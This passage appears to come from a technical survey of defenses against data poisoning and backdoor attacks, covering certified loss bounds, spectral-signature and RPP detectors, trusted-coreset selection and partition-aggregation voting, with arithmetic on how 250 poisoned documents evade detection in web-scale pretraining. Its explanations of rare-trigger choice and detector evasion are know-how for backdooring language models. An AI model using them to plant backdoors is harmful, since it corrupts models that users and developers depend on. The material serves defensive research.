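Some robust methods limit how far the poison can move the parameters. This looks more promising, because a guarantee that w₂ stays close to zero would rule out the backdoor in the spam filter.

Sever has a guarantee of this kind for problems where the loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum. Up to constants and training imprecision, the learned parameters are within σ√η/ξ of the best ones, where ξ is the smallest curvature in any direction.

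The curvature has to come from clean data, which contain too little information about a rare trigger to determine its weight. In linear regression with squared loss, the weight on an input feature that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has curvature p. If p is one in a billion, ξ can be no larger than that, and the bound of 0.001σ becomes at least a million σ. When the trigger never occurs in clean data, the curvature is zero and there is no bound.

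With neural networks, there is also usually no single correct setting for the learned parameters to be close to, because many different settings can produce equally good models.

### An early certified bound on average loss

General theorems usually leave constants unspecified, so they rarely give a developer a number for a particular dataset. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a way to compute one. Their defender discards points outside a permitted region, such as those too far from the center of their class, and trains a simple classifier on the rest. For any parameters θ, the worst possible loss is approximately at most

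U(θ) = average loss on clean data + η × highest loss on any permitted point.

The second term covers the case where all the poison sits at the most damaging point the defender would accept. The algorithm repeatedly finds that point for the current model and updates the model to reduce its loss there and on the clean data. The lowest value of U it reaches is the certified bound. The damaging points it finds form an actual attack, which shows how close the bound is to the true worst-case loss.

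The bound assumes that the loss is convex, that training and test losses are similar, and that discarding outliers does little harm to the clean data. Computing it also requires a clean dataset, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to assess a defense during design rather than to certify a deployed model.

In the first experiments, the defender knew the true center of each class, which a real defender would not. On two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish, none of the attacks tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%.

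Movie reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack. An actual attack that added 3% poison, or about 750 reviews to 25,000 clean ones, raised the test error from 12% to 23%, and the certified bound was considerably higher. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that the reviews contain many irrelevant words, which give an attacker plenty of freedom within the permitted region.

The defense was also weaker when the defender had to estimate the class centers from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift these estimates, and therefore the permitted region, and raise the error on handwritten digits to 40%. With 5% or less, the researchers could still certify that the image datasets were safe.

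Bounds like these are the right tool against availability attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues say they focus on these rather than on attacks against particular inputs or groups. If an attacker controls a steady share of the accounts on a review site, the number of fake reviews grows with the site, and a bound based on η measures the danger well.

If the number of fakes stays fixed instead, the second term of U shrinks as the dataset grows, which is consistent with what Halder and colleagues found for general damage. If the IMDB attacker still had 750 reviews but the clean set were a hundred times larger, the term would be about a hundredth of its original size for the same model and permitted region.

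### Bounding the error on triggered inputs instead

One could try to fix the problem by bounding the average error over triggered inputs rather than ordinary ones. The mathematics allows this, but the poisoned fraction that matters is then the share of poison among training examples that contain the trigger. A large dataset of N documents contains about Np clean documents with the trigger, so this share is about

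m / (m + Np).

Suppose a training set of 260 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the trigger occurs naturally in one document out of a billion. The expected number of clean documents with the trigger is then 0.26, so about 99.9% of the documents with the trigger are poisoned. Robust estimation needs the poisoned documents to be a minority of these, which would require the trigger to occur in more than about one in a million clean documents. To prevent that, the attacker only has to choose a trigger that is rarer in clean text than poisoned documents are in the training set.

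Diakonikolas and Kane describe a similar problem in estimating a mean. Suppose a single value that occurs with probability η carries all the information about the mean. An adversary who can alter a fraction η of the data can replace every occurrence of that value, leaving the defender no information about the mean. A backdoor attacker doesn't need to remove anything if the clean data never contained the trigger.

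A common phrase would be a worse trigger for the attacker. If one in 10,000 documents contains the phrase, the dataset has about 26,000 clean examples of it, and the poisoned documents make up only about 1% of those containing it. Ordinary use would also set off the backdoor, and somebody might notice.

Guarantees for a single chosen input, such as those of Gao and colleagues, involve no averaging, but they hold only if the attacker does not add a trigger to that input after training.

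The defender could create the missing examples by inserting the trigger into clean documents and leaving the correct response unchanged. That requires knowing the trigger, and a defender who knew it could instead search for the poisoned documents and delete them.

Without this knowledge, the defender has to prepare for every trigger the attacker might use. Manoj and Blum study one way to do this, adversarial training, which minimizes the loss under the worst allowed change to each input. Under their assumptions, this training either detects the poison, if there are enough poisoned examples, or produces a classifier that the triggers cannot fool.

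However, the learner must know the set of possible triggers in advance, and those triggers must not change the correct answer. These requirements may be manageable for small changes to an image. In text, almost any sequence of words could be a trigger, and many sequences change the correct answer.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to identifying the poisoned training examples. If that holds more widely, a defender who has no clean examples of the trigger has to find the poisoned examples in the training set.

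## Outlier detection loses its signal as the poisoned share shrinks

Many defenses look for poisoned examples by comparing each example with the rest of the training set. They assume that poison is measurably unusual, for example that it lies far from the average. Most of them estimate what is normal from the same dataset they are inspecting, so 250 poisoned examples have less effect on its statistics as the dataset grows.

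### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced one of the best-known detectors of this kind. It resembles the filtering algorithm for robust mean estimation, but it works on features, the numbers that an inner layer of a neural network computes for each input.

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poison included, and record the features of every example.
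2. Within each class, subtract the class's mean features from those of each example.
3. Find the direction in which the centered features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds them.
4. Score each example by the square of its centered features' component along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons, and train a new network on the rest.

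The method depends on training to make the poison stand out. A trigger very reliably predicts the attacker's chosen label, so training tends to amplify it in the network's features. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten equal classes, by adding 250 or 500 images with a trigger and a false label to one class. With 500 poisons, one round of removal left at most seven in the main network they tested. With 250, it left 57 in the worst case, too few to matter. The retrained network gave the false label to 2.0% of test images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one more varied class, "pets".

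The defender has to guess the number of poisons. A defender who allows for 500 poisons and doesn't know which class the attacker chose must remove 750 images from each of the ten classes, or about 15% of the training set.

### How far apart the poisons must be

Tran and colleagues prove that the poisons are separable if their features lie far enough from the clean ones. Let δ be the distance between the mean features of the clean and poisoned examples in a class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The condition is

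δ² ≥ 6σ²/η,

where η is the poisoned fraction of that class. There is then a cut-off along the top direction that fewer than a fraction η of the clean examples exceed, and that all but a fraction η of the poisons exceed.

The 1/η comes from two difficulties. The first is finding the direction that separates the poisons from the clean examples. The poisons add η(1 − η)δ² to the variance along the line between the two means, and this must exceed the natural variance in other directions, which can be as high as σ². The second is telling poisoned examples from clean ones once the direction is known. If the defender knows only the variance, a fraction η of the clean examples could lie as far as σ/√η from their mean, so the poisons must lie further out than that.

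Substituting η = m/N gives

δ ≥ σ√(6N/m).

For 500 poisons added to 5,000 clean images, the required distance is about 8.1σ. Pretraining text has no class labels to divide it into smaller groups, so N is the whole dataset. For 250 poisons among roughly 260 million documents, the required distance is about 2,500σ. If the number of poisons stays fixed, every hundredfold increase in the data raises the required distance tenfold. A smaller η therefore makes this guarantee harder to obtain, whereas in robust mean estimation it makes the guarantee tighter.

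The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the poisons are closer. Tran and colleagues' measurements for two attacks with 500 poisons imply distances of about 4.0σ and 5.6σ, where σ is the spread of the clean features in their widest direction. Both are well below 8.1σ, yet the filter removed nearly all the poison.

The second difficulty is also much smaller if the features roughly follow a bell curve. Only about one clean example in a million would then be more than 5σ from the mean, so poisons at 10σ would be easy to pick out of 260 million documents if the defender checked the right direction in feature space.

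### When the poisoned direction becomes visible

Random-matrix theory describes when that direction can be found. Suppose each example has d features, and the clean ones vary equally in every direction. In a finite sample, some directions still look wider than others by chance, with differences on the order of √(d/N). According to a standard result, the top direction reveals something about the poison only if

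η(δ/σ)² > √(d/N).

With η = m/N, this becomes

m > (σ/δ)² √(dN).

With the number of features and the distance δ fixed, the number of poisons needed for detection therefore grows with √N. The table lists this number for 1,000 features alongside the sufficient condition.

| Examples (N) | Distance that guarantees separation of 250 poisons | Poisons needed for a visible direction at δ = 4σ |
|---|---|---|
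| 5,000 | 11σ | 140 (2.8%) |
| 1,000,000 | 155σ | 2,000 (0.2%) |
| 260,000,000 | 2,500σ | 32,000 (0.012%) |

In the last column, the share of poisons needed for detection falls as the dataset grows, because more data average out the noise. Detection therefore gets easier if the attacker poisons a fixed percentage of the data. But the number of poisons needed rises more than 200-fold, so 250 poisons that are detectable among 5,000 examples are undetectable among a million. To be detectable among 260 million, they would have to lie about 45σ from the clean mean.

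Real features vary more in some directions than in others, which makes this detector less effective. In one attack that Tran and colleagues measured, the attacker labeled pictures of planes as birds. Judging by the figures, the clean bird images had a variance of about 285 in their widest direction, and the 500 planes added about 380 along their own direction. Fifty planes at the same distance would have added only about 45. The widest direction would then have reflected ordinary differences between birds, and the scores would have been nearly useless. To stand out from this natural variation, poison has to make up a roughly constant share of the data, so the number of poisoned examples needed for detection grows in proportion to N rather than √N.

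A defender could rescale the features so that clean data vary equally in every direction, but this requires a good estimate of how the clean data vary. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for finite samples does not help a defender facing few poisons. It replaces the 6 in the condition with a 10 and requires at least on the order of d log N poisons. For 1,000 features and 260 million documents, that is about 19,000 times an unspecified constant.

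### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A large poisoned share doesn't guarantee detection either. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a class with about 800 clean images and 100 poisoned images with closely matching features. The experimenters told the detector which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 images. For most of the image pairs tested, it found none of the 100 poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half.

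Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five detectors at once. The detectors removed examples that

- lay far from the center of their class,
- lay far from it along the line between the two class centers,
- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- fell outside the main directions of variation, or
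- lay far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

Existing attacks that weren't designed to evade outlier detectors failed against them. By adding 3% poisoned data, new attacks designed to evade the detectors raised a spam filter's test error from 3% to 24% and a movie-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

One way to evade outlier detection is to place the poisons close together, because an example with several near-copies no longer looks isolated. Koh and colleagues prove that for some common two-class models, attacks that use only two distinct points can be as damaging as more spread-out ones. Clustering also helps an attacker with a fixed number of poisons get past the nearest-neighbor detector. Six near-identical poisons each have five close neighbors, so all six pass, however many clean examples surround them.

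The other idea was to treat the detectors as constraints and search for the most damaging examples that satisfied them. To reduce the computation this search takes, the attacker first picks the faulty model they want the defender to learn, then looks for examples that lead training toward it. The attacker can require these examples to have a low loss under the faulty model, so a defense that discards high-loss examples doesn't remove them.

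These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and they attacked linear classifiers. They wanted to raise the average error, and that damage shrinks as the poisoned share shrinks. Their methods for avoiding detection do not depend on that goal, so a backdoor attacker could use them too.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied similar filters for a model that updates after every new example. If the filter only rejects inputs above a certain size, an attacker can push the model as close as they like to a chosen target. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on how close they want to get, the size limit and the learning rate, but not on how many clean examples came before. This attacker can add the poison last, so no clean examples follow to undo its effect.

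In the same analysis, Wang and colleagues also found filters that work against any number of poisoned examples. The defender computes the class centers from clean data that the attacker cannot change. If the filter accepts only examples close enough to those centers, no amount of accepted poison can produce certain faulty models. A tight limit also rejects clean examples, so this works best when the classes are well separated. The advantage over spectral signatures is that trusted data defines what is normal, so the poisoned share cannot affect the definition.

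### A backdoor can look like a rare natural feature

All these detectors assume that poison differs from clean data in some particular way. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that such an assumption is unavoidable, because without one nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature of the data.

They support this with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each training image was plausible and correctly labeled, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make a classifier trained on unmodified data answer "tennis ball".

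They then list the assumptions behind existing defenses and show how each can fail. Spectral signatures assume that clean and poisoned examples have different features, but an attacker can design poisoned examples whose features don't differ. Other defenses assume that the trigger is small, but the hat isn't. Others assume that poison doesn't help the model on clean data, but correctly labeled poison may.

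Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples of it. For a backdoor, this output could measure how strongly the model favors the attacker's label. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changed the labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm uses a cheaper approximation. The reasoning behind the assumption is that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the one the attacker planted.

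This definition is promising for fixed-count attacks because it depends on k rather than on the poisoned share. However, natural features can be strong too. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed, where one more picture quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. A web-scale dataset contains many rare names, words and facts that a model learns from a few documents. A detector that removed the strongest features might remove much of this knowledge before it reached the backdoor.

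### Testing how stable each prediction is

Since 2018, researchers have developed detectors that rely less on statistics of the whole dataset. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a trigger tends to dominate a model's prediction. Random noise often changes the prediction for a clean image but has much less effect on the prediction for an image with a trigger.

The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect dataset, then makes several noisy copies of each image (three in the main tests). For each copy, they record the largest change in any class's probability, and they average these changes to get the image's score. They also score a small set of images known to be clean and set a threshold that about 5% of these fall below. They treat any training image that scores at or below the threshold as poisoned.

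Lin and colleagues prove that this procedure detects a poisoned image if

size of trigger ≥ s × [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability the model gives the attacker's class when the trigger is present. ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, and q is an upper limit on the probability of the attacker's class for a noisy image without the trigger. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Neither η nor m appears in the condition, and the defender doesn't need to know them.

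The poison count still matters indirectly, because the method assumes the preliminary model has learned the backdoor. If 250 poisons take effect only late in training, a short preliminary run may end before the model learns it.

In tests on four image datasets, RPP certified between 84.5% and 100% of the poisons but also flagged between 1.2% and 31.2% of the clean images. In theory, the false-positive rate with 100 trusted images should be about 6%, so the theory's assumptions evidently did not hold in some of the tests. One possible reason is that the model's predictions were more stable on the inspected images because it had trained on them but not on the trusted ones.

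Lin and colleagues mainly studied datasets where some classes are much larger than others. They made nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes smaller than the remaining one and tested ten attacks. Against BadNets, the simple patch attack, spectral signatures detected 55.6% of the poisons when the largest class was twice the size of the others, and 29.7% when it was a hundred times the size. RPP detected 96.7% and 100% in the same two cases. It did worse against some other attacks, and its lowest detection rate at the hundredfold imbalance was 52.2%.

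Attackers who knew about RPP could weaken it but not defeat it. When they used a smaller trigger, they had to poison 10% of the data to keep the backdoor working. RPP then found 99.7% of the poisons when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

In a web-scale dataset of 260 million documents, a detector whose false-positive rate stays at 5% would flag 13 million clean documents to find at most 250 poisoned ones. Discarding them all might be acceptable, but no one could check them by hand. RPP also adds noise to pixels and measures the trigger's size in pixels, so it would need a different kind of perturbation for text.

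### Keeping a trusted subset

A defender can keep only the examples they trust most instead of removing suspicious ones. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) treats this as finding a coreset, a subset small enough to train on quickly but informative enough to replace the full dataset. Its method, ABCS, doesn't have to find every clean example, so it can leave out the doubtful ones.

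It uses the observation that networks usually learn a backdoor faster than the main task. After a few passes over the data, the network is very sure about the poisoned images but still uncertain about many clean ones. ABCS measures this uncertainty by entropy,

H(x) = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability the network gives to class c, and the sum covers all the classes. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when it considers every class equally likely.

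A measurement from a single pass was unreliable, so ABCS rescales the entropies in each pass and averages them over 40 passes. During each pass, it also trains the network to make less confident predictions on examples where its confidence is already low, which widens the gap between clean and poisoned images. It then keeps the examples with the highest average entropy and trains a network on them from scratch. A warm-up stage determines how many examples to keep, so the defender needs neither a clean reference set nor an estimate of η.

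On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, ABCS kept about 55% of the images. Across eight attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from above 95% to 1.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training. With the hardest attack, 0.54% of the kept images were poisoned, or about 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images, and the attack still worked 5.7% of the time.

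The tests of these three methods all used far larger shares of poison than 250 documents in a web-scale dataset.

| Method | Poison in the tests | Does the defender need to know η? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | As few as 250 images, 4.8% of one class and 0.5% of the dataset | Yes, or an upper limit on the count |
| RPP | As few as 18 images (0.3%), in a test of the attack rather than the detector | No, but needs trusted clean examples |
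| ABCS | 2,500 images (5%) in the main comparison | No |

Other kinds of data show a similar gap. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied spectral signatures to models of computer code, where every attack succeeded completely even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. That share is still about 10,000 times larger than 250 documents out of 260 million.

ABCS keeps the examples about which the model is most uncertain, so it could end up keeping the poison if the poisoned share were much smaller. With 2,500 poisoned images, the trigger appears many times in every pass, and the network's predictions on it quickly become confident. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, models began to respond to the trigger only after roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents. Until then, a model would probably be as uncertain about the poison as about any other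 rare text. Documents that train a model to produce gibberish would be an extreme case, because no model can learn to predict random text with confidence.

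## Partition aggregation and its guarantee by count

A defender who cannot find 250 poisoned documents can still limit each one's influence. Partition aggregation trains many models on separate pieces of the dataset and takes a majority vote of their predictions. It certifies that each prediction will stay the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is within a given limit, so the guarantee applies directly to an attacker who adds a fixed number of examples. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) calls voting ensembles the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning.

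### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard method for classifiers.

1. Choose a number of partitions, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any example into a whole number. Divide each example's number by k and use the remainder to pick its partition. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
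2. Train one base model on each partition, without showing it any of the others.
3. To classify an input, ask all k base models and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

An example's partition must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to partitions in turn, one inserted example would shift every later one into a different partition and could change every model.

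Training on the same partition must also always produce the same model. Otherwise a model whose partition contains no poison might change its vote by chance. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seed.

### Why the winner survives

Inserting or deleting one example changes one partition, and therefore at most one base model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker switches that model's vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two.

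After m changes, the lead has shrunk by at most 2m. If the winner had n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the winner is certain to stay ahead when

n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2m + 1.

The certified radius is the largest m that satisfies this. A lead of 2m is enough if the winner would also win a tie.

Suppose 11 base models classify a picture, and seven vote for "cat", two for "dog" and two for "rabbit". The lead is five, so the certified radius is two. Two poisoned images could at worst turn two cat votes into dog votes, which would leave cat ahead five to four. A third could put dog ahead five to four.

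Replacing an example can count as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one. The new version may hash to a different partition, so a single replacement can change two votes. Two replacements could leave cat with three votes and dog with six, so the radius of two covers two insertions but only one replacement. An attacker who publishes new web pages only inserts documents, so each document counts as one change.

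Other certificates count changes differently. Rose and Oprea assume the attacker can replace training examples but cannot insert or delete any. Under their definition, a radius of 250 would cover 250 replacements, twice as many as under Levine and Feizi's, but no inserted documents.

### At least 501 models for 250 documents

A unanimous vote gives the largest possible lead, k. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed (k − 1)/2, rounded down, however accurate the base models are. Levine and Feizi give the limit as k/2, which matters only when k is even and the winner would also win a tie.

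To certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, the defender needs a lead of 501 votes. That requires at least 501 partitions if the vote is unanimous, and more if any votes differ.

| Winner's share of the votes | Runner-up's share | Approximate number of partitions needed for a radius of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 501 |
| 80% | 10% | 716 |
| 60% | 20% | 1,253 |
| 40% | 30% | 5,010 |

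### What happens as the dataset grows

Neither the size of the dataset nor the poisoned fraction appears in the certificate. How the guarantee changes with more data depends on how the defender sets k, the number of partitions. The table compares a defender who always uses 1,001 partitions with one who always puts 1,000 examples in each partition.

| Training examples (N) | Highest possible radius with 1,001 partitions | Highest possible radius with 1,000 examples per partition |
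|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 (0.5% of the data) | 49 (0.05%) |
| 1,000,000 | 500 (0.05%) | 499 (0.05%) |
| 100,000,000 | 500 (0.0005%) | 49,999 (0.05%) |

With k fixed, the highest possible radius stays the same as N grows. It therefore covers a shrinking fraction of the data, but an attacker with 250 documents remains below the limit at every dataset size. Each base model also gets more data, which should make it more accurate and increase agreement among the votes.

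With the partition size fixed, k and the highest possible radius both grow in proportion to N. This gives a guarantee for a fixed fraction of the data, just under 1/(2s) for partitions of s examples. But the base models never improve, because each still trains on only 1,000 examples even when the dataset contains 100 million. Most of the extra protection is unnecessary against a fixed-count attacker. A defender could instead let k grow more slowly than N, so that the partitions increase in both number and size.

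### What the certificate says about a trigger

An input's certificate no longer applies once the attacker adds a trigger to it, but the defender can count the votes on the input as received, including the trigger.

The defender doesn't need a clean dataset to use this guarantee, because it covers deleting examples as well as inserting them. Suppose the training data contain up to 250 inserted poisons, and the ensemble's winning class leads by at least 501 votes on some triggered input. Deleting the poisons could not change the winner, so an ensemble trained on the clean data would give the same answer to that input.

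This is much closer to what a defender wants than a limit on average error, and it requires no knowledge of the trigger. But the clean ensemble's answer may be wrong. For example, a certificate would not prevent the tennis-ball mistake that Khaddaj and colleagues found, because poison did not cause it. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that these defenses protect against backdoors if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

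Certificates for ordinary test inputs also don't guarantee a large lead on inputs that contain the trigger. An unfamiliar string might change some base models' answers even if none of them was trained on poison, which could leave the lead too small for a certificate. A developer could treat a small lead as a warning and withhold the answer, but would then refuse some harmless requests too.

Rose and Oprea aim for a stronger guarantee, under which the answer stays the same even if the attacker changes the training data, the test input, or both. Their method trains on random subsets of the data and adds random noise to both the training examples and the test input. It covers changes to the test input only up to a set size, which suits small alterations to an image better than arbitrary phrases added to a text.

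### Results on small image datasets

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They reported the median certified radius, the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Images per model | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
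|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On MNIST, the ensemble certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. No earlier method could certify individual predictions against such general poisoning. Voting also worked well with poor base models. With 3,000 partitions, the average model was wrong about half the time, but the ensemble was right on 93.4% of images, because wrong votes can spread over nine other digits while correct votes all go to the same one.

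On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions, k, from 50 to 250 raised the highest possible radius about fivefold, but the median radius fell from nine to five because the base models became so inaccurate that they rarely agreed. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble classified fewer than half of the images correctly, so there was no median to report.

These figures assume the attacker can use the whole budget against each test image separately. That is right for an attacker with a single target, but too pessimistic for one who needs the same poison to work on many images at once.

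Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can only change labels. Every base model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need partitioning. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, this raised accuracy to 89.0% and gave a median radius of 392 flipped labels. This version offers no guarantee against inserted examples, because a poisoned image could affect every base model.

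### Spreading each example over several models

The basic proof assumes that every poisoned example reaches a model that voted for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a method that relies on this assumption less often.

Finite Aggregation splits the data into kd small parts, where the defender chooses d, and trains kd base models. Each part goes to d models, and each model trains on d parts. A base model therefore still trains on about 1/k of the data, as in the basic method, but the training sets overlap.

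A poisoned example now affects d models, but some changed votes reduce the winner's lead more than others. Switching a model's vote from the winner to a chosen rival reduces the lead by two. Switching it from a third class to the rival reduces the lead by one, and if the model already voted for the rival, the attacker can't reduce the lead any further through that model.

Suppose d = 16, and of the 16 models that share one part, ten voted for the winner, two for a third class and four for the rival. Poisoning that part can reduce the lead by at most 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 votes, rather than 32. The defender calculates this number for every part and adds the m largest. If the total is smaller than the lead, m changes cannot put the rival ahead. The defender repeats the check for every other rival.

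Wang and colleagues increased the share of test images certified at a given number of changes by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10, with about the same accuracy on clean data. On a set of German traffic signs, the share rose by up to 4.77 points. The method needs d times as many models, each with as much training data as before. The largest CIFAR-10 gain used 1,600 models instead of 50.

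### Run-off elections

The two rabbit votes in the earlier example did not help cat stay ahead of dog. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses such votes by holding a second round between the two classes with the most votes. Every base model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose the models that voted for dog or rabbit all had cat as their second choice. Cat then beats either rival by nine votes to two in the second round. With a lead of seven, it still wins if three votes change, one more than in the single-round vote.

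The proof is more complicated with two rounds because the attacker has more ways to interfere. They might turn second-round votes against cat, eliminate cat in the first round by getting both rivals ahead of it, or help a third class overtake the runner-up and then beat cat. The certified radius is one less than the fewest changes needed for any of these attacks. In the example, the minimum is the four changes needed to eliminate cat in the first round, so the radius is three.

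A run-off can also weaken the certificate. If the rabbit voters had preferred dog to cat, cat would have won the second round by only seven to four, a lead that survives just one change. In the experiments, run-offs slightly reduced accuracy on clean data but helped against larger attacks.

The run-off's main advantage over Finite Aggregation is that it takes less compute, because it needs no extra models. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. With k = 50, the run-off certified more images against 15 or more changes than Finite Aggregation with d = 32.

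Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several models on each partition with different random seeds and averaging their scores. On MNIST, with 1,200 partitions and 16 models per partition, combining this with a run-off certified 44.8% of test images against 500 changes. Finite Aggregation certified 32.0% with the same training compute.

None of these methods raises the limit of about k/2. In Finite Aggregation, a unanimous vote gives a lead of kd, but each poisoned example can reduce it by 2d. In a run-off, the lead cannot exceed k. According to Wang and Feizi, a conjecture about the limits of poisoning defenses implies that partition aggregation is already nearly optimal when its base models learn efficiently enough.

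### Costs on a larger image task

Wang and Feizi tested partition aggregation on a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. They divided the layer widths of each of the k base models by √k. The computation in most layers is proportional to the square of the width, so in theory all k models together need about as much computation as one model of the original width.

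| | Single model | k = 3 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 5.3 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Time to classify 50,000 images | 14.8 seconds | 28.9 seconds | 119.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 35.9% | 18.3% |
| Highest possible radius | – | 1 | 7 |

Training took less compute than for a single model, but classification was up to eight times slower because some layers didn't shrink as fast as assumed in theory. The loss of accuracy was far more serious. With sixteen partitions, which can certify at most seven insertions, the model lost about two-thirds of its accuracy. The loss was smaller on easier tests. When the correct class only had to be among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2%.

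To estimate how many partitions (k) a task can tolerate, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples a model needs to reach acceptable accuracy. If a model needs 100,000 examples and the dataset has a million, k should be about ten. A developer can find out how many examples are needed by training one model on a small part of the data, which takes little compute. k can grow in proportion to the dataset as long as the task and the required accuracy stay the same.

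Some datasets are too small to split even for modest guarantees. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cora-ML, a standard dataset for models that classify nodes in a graph. With 281 partitions, each base model gets an average of about four labeled nodes to learn seven classes. Even 80 partitions reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%.

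### One poisoned example rarely changes a vote

The proof allows for a single poisoned example taking over a base model, but real attacks usually need more. Wang and Feizi planted simple patch backdoors like BadNets in their ImageNet models, with a black square as the trigger. With a one-pixel square, they used 1,281 poisoned images, far more than the seven changes the ensemble of 16 could certify against. The attack succeeded 67.4% of the time on the single model but only 0.35% of the time on the ensemble.

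Partitioning helped because the number of poisoned images mattered as well as their share. Splitting the data leaves the share in each partition roughly unchanged but divides the number by k, so each model here had only about 80 poisoned images. Wang and Feizi point out that if success depended on the share alone, every base model would be as vulnerable as a single model trained on all the data, and voting would not help. The near-constant number of poisons an attack needs, which is a problem for other defenses, therefore helps this one, because the attacker has to supply enough for many models.

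The ensemble's advantage disappears if very little poison is enough to compromise each model. With a square 16 pixels wide, an attack using 384 poisoned images succeeded 98.3% of the time against the single model and 97.3% against the ensemble, where each model had about 24 of those images. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that partition ensembles for text generation can also resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee.

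A certificate could take advantage of this if the defender could prove how many changes each base model withstands. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does so for flipped labels, with a method called EnsembleCert. For every base model and class, EnsembleCert calculates the smallest number of flips that would make the model vote for that class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that would defeat the winning class with the fewest total flips.

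In the example with 11 models, an attacker has to change three votes to overturn the prediction of cat. If each model needs at least 20 flipped labels to change its vote, the attack takes at least 60 flips, so the ensemble withstands 59 flips rather than two. The limit of about k/2 still applies to changed votes but no longer to flipped labels.

This can make the guarantee stronger with fewer partitions, contrary to the usual advice to use as many as possible. On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it certified a median of 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images, unlike those of Levine and Feizi.

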